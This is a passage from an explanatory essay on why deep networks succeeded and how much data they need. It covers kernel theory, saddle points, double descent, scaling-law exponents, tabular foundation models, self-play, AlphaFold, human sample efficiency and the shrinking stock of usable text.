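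d₀ is the number of relevant directions, and r² is how many times more the inputs vary along those directions than along the others. To learn a polynomial of degree p, a kernel needs about the effective dimension to the power p. With 1,024 inputs, 16 relevant directions and equal variation everywhere, the effective dimension is 1,024, and a polynomial of degree four takes about a trillion examples. If the relevant directions vary 64 times as much as the rest, it falls to 16, and about 65,000 examples are enough. A kernel does well, then, when the most conspicuous variation in the data is also the variation that matters.

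Photographs are roughly like that, because most of the variation in a picture is in its broad patches of light and dark, and the label depends mostly on those patches. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothes. On the original pictures, kernels and a two-layer network had similar accuracy. When they added noise to the fine detail, which spreads the variation more evenly, the kernels got worse much faster than the network. A similar pattern appeared with a convolutional network and its matching kernel on CIFAR-10 when noise replaced the broad patches.

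The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't fully explain deep learning's historical success. ImageNet had no added noise, and the networks had no advantage on the clothing images without it. Stronger networks do have an advantage. Damian and colleagues cite a test on CIFAR-10 in which the kernel corresponding to a deep network was more than 20% less accurate than a deep network trained with the best methods. Learned features probably account for much of that difference, and for much of AlexNet's lead, but these theorems don't quantify their contribution.

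### Why bad valleys did less harm than people feared

Learned features don't help if gradient descent gets stuck in a poor valley, which critics in the 1990s feared would happen. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and others argued that a large network has few such valleys. At a point where the slope is zero, the error surface may curve up or down along each direction, and the point is a valley only if the surface curves up along all of them. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, one flat point in 1,024 would be a valley in a network with 10 weights, and about one in 10³⁰ in a network with 100. Almost all the rest would be saddle points, where the error still falls in at least one direction.

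Among the flat points of the error surface, those with lower error have more directions that curve upwards, so true minima, where every direction curves upwards, tend to have low error. Dauphin and others found this pattern in small networks trained on digits and tiny photographs, where the flat points with the highest error had the most directions curving downwards.

Anna Choromanska and others, LeCun among them, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 with equations from the physics of disordered magnets. In their model of a large network, nearly all the valleys that matter lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible error. The equations depend on assuming, among other things, that the input has no effect on which units switch on, and this is plainly false for any working network. Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained small networks repeatedly from different starting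 weights, and the results varied a lot for the smallest networks and much less for larger ones.

This explains why local minima, which worried people for twenty years, turned out to be only a small disadvantage for neural networks. It doesn't give networks an advantage over support vector machines, whose training problem has only one minimum. It also doesn't explain failures like that of Glorot and Bengio's sigmoid network, which had nothing to do with local minima.

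### More weights than examples

The other old fear was overfitting. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and others gave the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 random labels, so that a frog might be labeled a truck. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned every label, but it classified only a tenth of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing. The same network, trained on the true labels without data augmentation or any penalty on large weights, also fitted every training picture but classified about 86% of new ones correctly.

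This result was hard to reconcile with the 1998 formula from LeCun and colleagues, in which the gap between training and test error depends only on capacity and the number of examples. Both were the same in the two experiments, but the gap was 90 percentage points in one and 14 in the other.

Part of the explanation may be which solution training finds. If a model with two weights is trained on a single example with inputs 3 and 1 and correct output 10, any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 fit it exactly, including (0, 10) and (3, 1). Gradient descent starting from zero changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so it reaches (3, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. In such a model, small weights make the output change gradually between examples. But Chiyuan Zhang and others warned against relying too heavily on this explanation, because one way of preparing the MNIST digits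 led to larger weights and half the test error.

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and others plotted test error across the full range of model sizes. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks described, and peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. At that size, very few solutions fit the data, and they are erratic. Larger models can fit the data in many ways, training tends to find a smooth solution, and the error falls again. Researchers in the 1980s mostly compared networks below or near the peak size, which may be why they concluded that bigger networks were worse.

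However, Belkin and others found the same curve with random features, and a similar one with decision trees. Kernel methods can also fit their training data exactly and still do well on new examples. So this work shows that large networks need not fail, but doesn't explain why they should do better than other methods.

### What sets the slope of a scaling law

A theory of why data helps ought to predict how much it helps, which means predicting the exponents in the measured scaling laws. One account derives them from the shape of the data. Yasaman Bahri and others (2024) start from the fact that a picture with thousands of pixels varies in far fewer independent ways. Call that number d. A learner fills in the answer for a new case from nearby examples, and with D examples the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as 1/D^(1/d). If the true function is smooth and the learner joins the examples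 with straight pieces, its mistakes shrink as the square of the gap. The squared error then shrinks as the fourth power:

error ∝ 1 / D^(4/d)

If d is 4, sixteen times as much data halves the gap and cuts the error to a sixteenth, but if d is 40, it cuts the error by only about a quarter.

Eric Michaud and others (2023) instead suppose that a task consists of many separate skills, which a network learns in order from most to least common. If the k-th most common skill comes up in proportion to 1/k², a network that has learned the 10 most common skills has an error of about a tenth, and one that has learned 100 has an error of about a hundredth. The 100th skill comes up a hundredth as often as the 10th, so the network needs a hundred times as much data to cut its error tenfold. The error is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. On an artificial task with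 skills built in at such frequencies, networks learned the skills one by one, and the total error followed a smooth power law. Finding the skills in real text is much harder.

The two accounts predict different exponents, so published figures offer a rough test. If the data's dimension sets the exponents, error should fall at the same rate with more parameters as with more data. If skills set them, and the exponent for parameters is a, the exponent for data should be a/(1 + a).

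| Source of the exponents | Parameters | Data | Data exponent if skills set the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| DeepMind's formula, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 |

The corrected formula fits the dimension account quite well, and neither row fits the skills account. But the dimension account gives two very different estimates for ordinary text, since 4/d = 0.095 implies 42 dimensions and 4/d = 0.366 implies 11. Much of the difference arises because DeepMind subtracted the loss that no model can avoid and OpenAI did not. The estimated number of dimensions, supposedly a property of the data, therefore depends heavily on how researchers fit the curve.

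Both accounts also attribute the slope mostly to the data, which is hard to reconcile with the different slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and transformers. They also found a steeper slope for a one-layer LSTM than for a two-layer one, and they cite a 2021 study of speech in which transformers again improved faster than LSTMs. A defender of these accounts could reply that an LSTM makes poor use of distant words and so in effect faces a different task. That may be right, but it would mean that what a network can gain from the data depends partly on its design.

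In 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore proposed an explanation for the parameter exponent that depends little on the data. A language model has to represent far more concepts than its layers have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which suggests that doubling the width should halve the loss above the unavoidable minimum. The open models they examined came close to this. If the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, the parameter exponent should be about 0.33, near DeepMind's 0.348.

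### Hardware, history and unfinished mathematics

Fast chips were necessary but can't explain the networks' lead, since kernels can use them too, as Lu and colleagues showed.

The mathematics has improved since 2019, when it consisted of scattered results for narrow types of network. Theorists can now prove that gradient descent finds useful features, and that in some settings it needs hardly more examples than the best possible method. But the networks in those proofs have two layers, often trained one after the other, and their inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. No comparable theorem covers AlexNet on photographs or a transformer on text. Zhang and colleagues still describe the theory of how networks learn features from data as "largely incomplete".

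Part of the explanation may not be mathematical. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, point out that no learning method is best on every conceivable problem, so a successful one must suit the problems people have. They argue that deep learning acquired this fit as researchers copied what worked from earlier papers and dropped the rest. Backpropagation and automatic tuning sped this up, because a network can adjust to a change in one part that would break an ordinary program. They admit that the account is qualitative, and it would fit almost any method that people had worked on for long enough. Still, it suggests that theorems about generic networks explain so little of the lead partly because the networks that won in 2012 already had decades of other people's choices built into them.

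## Tasks where data are scarce, and how much less data people need

Photographs, speech and text exist in enormous quantities, but most spreadsheets are small. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, report that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a public library of tables, have fewer than 10,000 rows. If neural networks succeeded because of large datasets, they should do badly on small tables. For a long time they did, though the number of rows only partly explains why.

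### Decision trees on small tables

Gradient-boosted trees are the method to beat on tabular data. A decision tree sorts rows into groups by rules about single columns, such as whether a flat is larger than 50 square metres, and makes one prediction for each group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain. Suppose the first tree predicts a rent of 1,200 for every large flat, but one near a station costs 1,500, so the error is 300. A second tree might add 200 for flats near a station, which leaves an error of 100 for later trees to correct.

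Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree methods with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows each. They tried about 400 combinations of settings per dataset. The tree methods performed better no matter how much the networks were tuned, and they also trained faster.

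Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the tables to find out why. When they smoothed the target values in the training rows, the trees got much worse and the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the real patterns were jagged and the networks had been missing them. Adding useless columns hurt plain networks more than trees.

The most informative test was to rotate the data, replacing the columns with mixtures of them. For example, age and income could become 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income and 0.8 × income − 0.6 × age. This loses no information, but a simple rule such as "age over 30" now involves both columns. After random rotations, the networks beat the trees. A plain network does equally well on either version because its first layer mixes the inputs anyway. Rotation hurts trees because they depend on the original columns being meaningful.

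This fits the theory of learned features fairly well. In those theorems, the useful directions can point anywhere, and a network needs many examples to find them. In a spreadsheet, the useful directions usually line up with the columns somebody chose to record, so a tree starts with an advantage over a plain network, which has to learn those directions from data.

The gap seemed to shrink with more rows in most of the 14 tasks where Grinsztajn and colleagues could compare 10,000 training rows with 50,000. But in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) compared methods across 176 datasets and found that boosted trees did comparatively better on the larger ones. XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, was the best of 19 methods on the seven largest. The table gives average ranks, where a lower number is better.

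| Method | Rank on 98 tables | Rank on 57 tables of up to 1,250 rows |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| TabPFN, early version | 5.89 | 4.88 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 6.87 | 8.30 |
| ResNet, an ordinary neural network | 7.65 | 6.75 |

The ordinary network ranks above XGBoost on the small tables and below it overall, which does not fit the view that neural networks need large datasets and trees do not. However, Grinsztajn and colleagues added rows to the same tables, whereas McElfresh and colleagues compared different tables, and their large ones may have differed in other ways. Trees also did better on irregular data, such as tables with very skewed columns. The same-table comparison is a cleaner test of what extra rows do, but it covered only 14 tasks. McElfresh and colleagues also found that, for about a third of their datasets, lightly tuning CatBoost mattered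 more than choosing between trees and networks.

### A network trained on invented tables

Hollmann and colleagues trained their network, TabPFN, entirely on artificial tables. A program generated about 100 million of them. For each table, it drew a random web of causes and effects, fed noise in at one end, and passed the numbers along through random functions, some smooth and some with sudden jumps. It then picked a few points in the web as columns and another as the answer. During training, the network received each table with some answers hidden and had to predict them.

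To use TabPFN on a real table, a person supplies the rows with known answers together with the rows that lack them, and the network predicts the missing answers in a single pass, without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, which is also how a language model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On the classification tasks, TabPFN averaged 0.952 after tuning and CatBoost 0.822. This scaling can make small differences look large, and CatBoost still won on some datasets. But TabPFN needed only 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. Training it beforehand had taken two weeks on eight gaming graphics cards.

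By late 2026 many networks of this type were competing with one another. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that also learned only from artificial tables. It came 11th of 99 entries on TabArena, a public ranking over 51 datasets that includes tuned boosted trees. Its Elo rating was 1,676, on a scale that sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000. By the usual Elo formula, it would beat that forest about 98% of the time. More relevant here, changing only the program that generates the tables added 228 points on regression, the prediction of numbers, so the quality of the data mattered a lot even though all of it was artificial.

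Trees are still useful. Cheng and colleagues call them highly competitive, even while promoting a rival method. A random forest with default settings is also much easier to beat than a well-tuned boosted tree. In medicine, one 2026 paper states its conclusion in its title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

TabPFN weakens the claim that internet data were essential, because it used none. It barely weakens the broader claim that networks need a lot of data, since it used 100 million tables. Generating those tables took computing power and human knowledge of what real tables tend to look like. Cireşan and colleagues had similarly relied on knowing which distortions leave a digit readable.

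### When computing makes the data

Board games are the purest case of data made by computing. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which David Silver and others described in 2017, started with random weights and the rules of chess, and learned by playing against itself. For each position its network gives a probability p for every legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program uses these to look several moves ahead, which produces better move probabilities, π. Training reduces

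error = (z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

where z is the actual result. If the forecast was 0.4 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second part pulls the network's move choices towards those of the search. So the rules supply one label and the search supplies the other.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and then beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the games and fewer than 100 to train the network on them, so nearly all the hardware was used to produce data.

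In an earlier experiment with the game of Go, DeepMind trained two networks of the same design, one on games that strong players had played on an online server and the other through self-play. The network trained on human games played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

Games are harder to learn when a beginner playing at random almost never succeeds. For StarCraft II, a complicated war game, DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, estimates that it then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. The essay also describes EfficientZero V2, which is not given the rules. It learns a model of the game from experience and practises inside that model. With two hours of real play per game, it beat the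 human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. On *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scored about 100, while people score about 70,000.

Language models now do something similar in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions from people. Its score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

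That starting point was probably necessary. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way to turn computing power into synthetic data, and notes that it works only if the model already has some chance of finding a right answer. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, that figure falls to 0.006%, and the model almost never has a correct solution to learn from. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because some random games still end in checkmate. Random text almost never solves an equation, so in mathematics synthetic data supplemented internet data rather than replacing it.

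### AlphaFold's 170,000 structures

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from laboratory measurements, which a program cannot generate by playing a game. Over several decades, laboratories had worked out about 170,000 protein structures and deposited them in a public archive. In a blind test in 2020, half of AlphaFold's predictions placed the protein's backbone within about one ångström of its measured position, roughly the width of an atom. The next best group's median error was nearly three times as large.

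AlphaFold 2's training set of 170,000 examples was about a seventh the size of the ImageNet contest's. Researchers who rebuilt the program as OpenFold found that 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full training set, gave nearly the same accuracy early in training, although the full set later gave slightly better results.

But AlphaFold had other data. For each protein, it searches databases of genetic sequences for related proteins, and one of these databases covers more than 2 billion sequences. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind also had an early version predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, then trained AlphaFold on the predictions that version was most confident about. Banko and Brill had tried much the same with confusable words, with mixed results.

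AlphaFold's design also helped. Its layers pass information between pairs of positions in a way that suits distances in space, so the network did not have to learn geometry from scratch. AlphaFold is good evidence that a deep network can succeed without web-scale labels if it has plenty of unlabelled data and a design that fits the problem. The data came from decades of publicly funded biology, not the web, and few other sciences have a comparable archive.

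### What a person learns from 200 million words

People learn language from far less text than any chatbot does. In a June 2026 essay, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 210 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many. Patel gives a ratio of close to a million, which would be right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. He concludes that recent progress has come mostly from adding and improving data, and that models may have hardly become more efficient at learning.

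Patel rejects the idea that evolution did most of people's training in advance, because the human genome is far too small to hold the billions of learned connections in a trained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, while the best models take up terabytes. His figure is generous, because 3 billion base pairs at two bits each need only 0.75 gigabytes. Patel accepts that the genome could still specify a good learning method and useful drives.

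In some comparisons, childhood experience probably explains more of people's advantage than the genome does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after 16 years of moving around in the world. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and others changed how the objects in a simple video game looked, so that people could no longer recognize ladders or monsters. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the disguised version. Prior knowledge therefore accounts for much of their speed, though the experiment doesn't separate knowledge people were born with from knowledge they picked up as children.

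Another reply is that a count of words leaves out what people take in through their senses. The same essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. But Patel and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, both point out that people born blind receive none of this and are no less intelligent. This objection is hard to answer, because if visual data made people learn efficiently, lacking it should do much more damage.

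The gwern.net essay also considers whether children learn quickly because they choose what to explore. In theory that could explain the whole gap, but what children choose to look at does not seem especially informative.

Size is a third possibility. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, more than any known model has parameters, and bigger networks need less data. Patel argues that this can't be enough, and the corrected Chinchilla formula supports him. For Chinchilla, the parameter penalty was 0.081 and the data penalty 0.075. An infinitely large network would have no parameter penalty, so its data penalty could rise to 0.156, or 2.08 times as much, for the same loss. The data could then shrink by a factor of

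2.08^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.4

from 1.4 trillion tokens to about 190 billion. That is still roughly a thousand times what a person hears. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because language models have been better than people at predicting the next token since at least 2022, so nobody knows how many words a person would need to reach Chinchilla's loss. But seven is a long way from a thousand.

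Defenders of deep learning also point to what a model can learn after training. Given one example of an unfamiliar notation, a good language model can often use it correctly within the same session. This suggests that the slow part of learning is building the general knowledge that new facts attach to. Patel replies that larger skills still require a great many examples. Companies pay hundreds of specialists to write examples for a single kind of office work, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without that many teachers. Both observations seem right. Models learn small things quickly within a session but large skills slowly in training, and a single ratio of how much data machines and people need obscures this difference.

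The BabyLM Challenge tests how well a language model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. In the first contest, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to imitate a child's education by presenting easy text first mostly failed. The 2024 contest included a track with pictures as well as text, but no entry beat the organisers' baselines, which is a little more evidence that sensory input doesn't easily explain why people need less data. The organisers also found that entries trained with more computing power tended to score higher, so part of the apparent efficiency came from using that power to go over the same words many times.

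These tests did not measure the broad knowledge that people want from a chatbot. A network can learn most of English grammar from 100 million words, but to learn organic chemistry it needs text that covers the subject. Much of the web's value to language models may come from the number of subjects it covers rather than the number of examples of each.

### How much text is left

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are about an eighth of the central estimate, so doubling that amount three times would use nearly all of the stock.

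Developers can also train on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and others (2023) trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and measured what repetition is worth. If a network makes a first pass through U tokens and then r further passes, their fit treats this as equivalent to

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

tokens of fresh text.

| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text |
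|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much text, but beyond 40 passes, more repetition adds almost nothing. Even unlimited repetition of a person's 200 million words would be equivalent to only 3.3 billion words of unrepeated text.

Those limits come partly from the training method. Konwoo Kim and others at Stanford asked in 2025 what they could achieve with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel attributes to a person. Networks trained with standard recipes soon overfitted. The best results came from a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual, much larger networks, and averaging the predictions of several networks. Together these changes helped about as much as having five times the data. Another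 group found in 2025 that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, keep improving for around 100 passes through the same data. Each pass hides different tokens, so repetition works rather like data augmentation for photographs.

Synthetic text is the other option. Ilia Shumailov and others showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get steadily worse, as rare material drops out, though later work found that keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevents this. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two results that are more promising. In a method from 2025, a model learns to write new documents from related ones in the same collection. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought. In 2026 Lee and others trained a network first on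 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns generated by simple random rules, and then on ordinary text. The network learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one without this preparation. It also did better than a network prepared with ten times as many tokens of web text. As with TabPFN, the network learned something useful from data with no human content, but here the gain was modest and the network still learned mostly from real text.

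In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), the research group Forethought argues that data shortages would not stop AI from rapidly improving itself once AI systems do most AI research. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, the last meaning subjects on which there is no data at all. It accepts that limited quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger language-model pretraining.

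Forethought expects two slowdowns. Models are good at working with transformers partly because people have written so much about them, and nobody will have written anything about what an AI invents next. Better examples will also be harder to produce once models surpass the experts who now write them. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time needed. It is even more optimistic about ordinary jobs, since 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience.

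The argument depends on AI researchers finding a learning method about as efficient as a person's. Human learning shows that such a method is possible, but not that researchers are close to finding one, and Forethought is unsure whether networks trained from scratch will ever be as efficient. Its forecast also assumes that past gains in efficiency will continue, though Forethought acknowledges that a large share of those gains may have come from better data. In the small experiments on model recipes and text collections, better text brought the larger gain. If the same is true of large models, past gains are weaker evidence of future progress without new data than Forethought's forecast requires.
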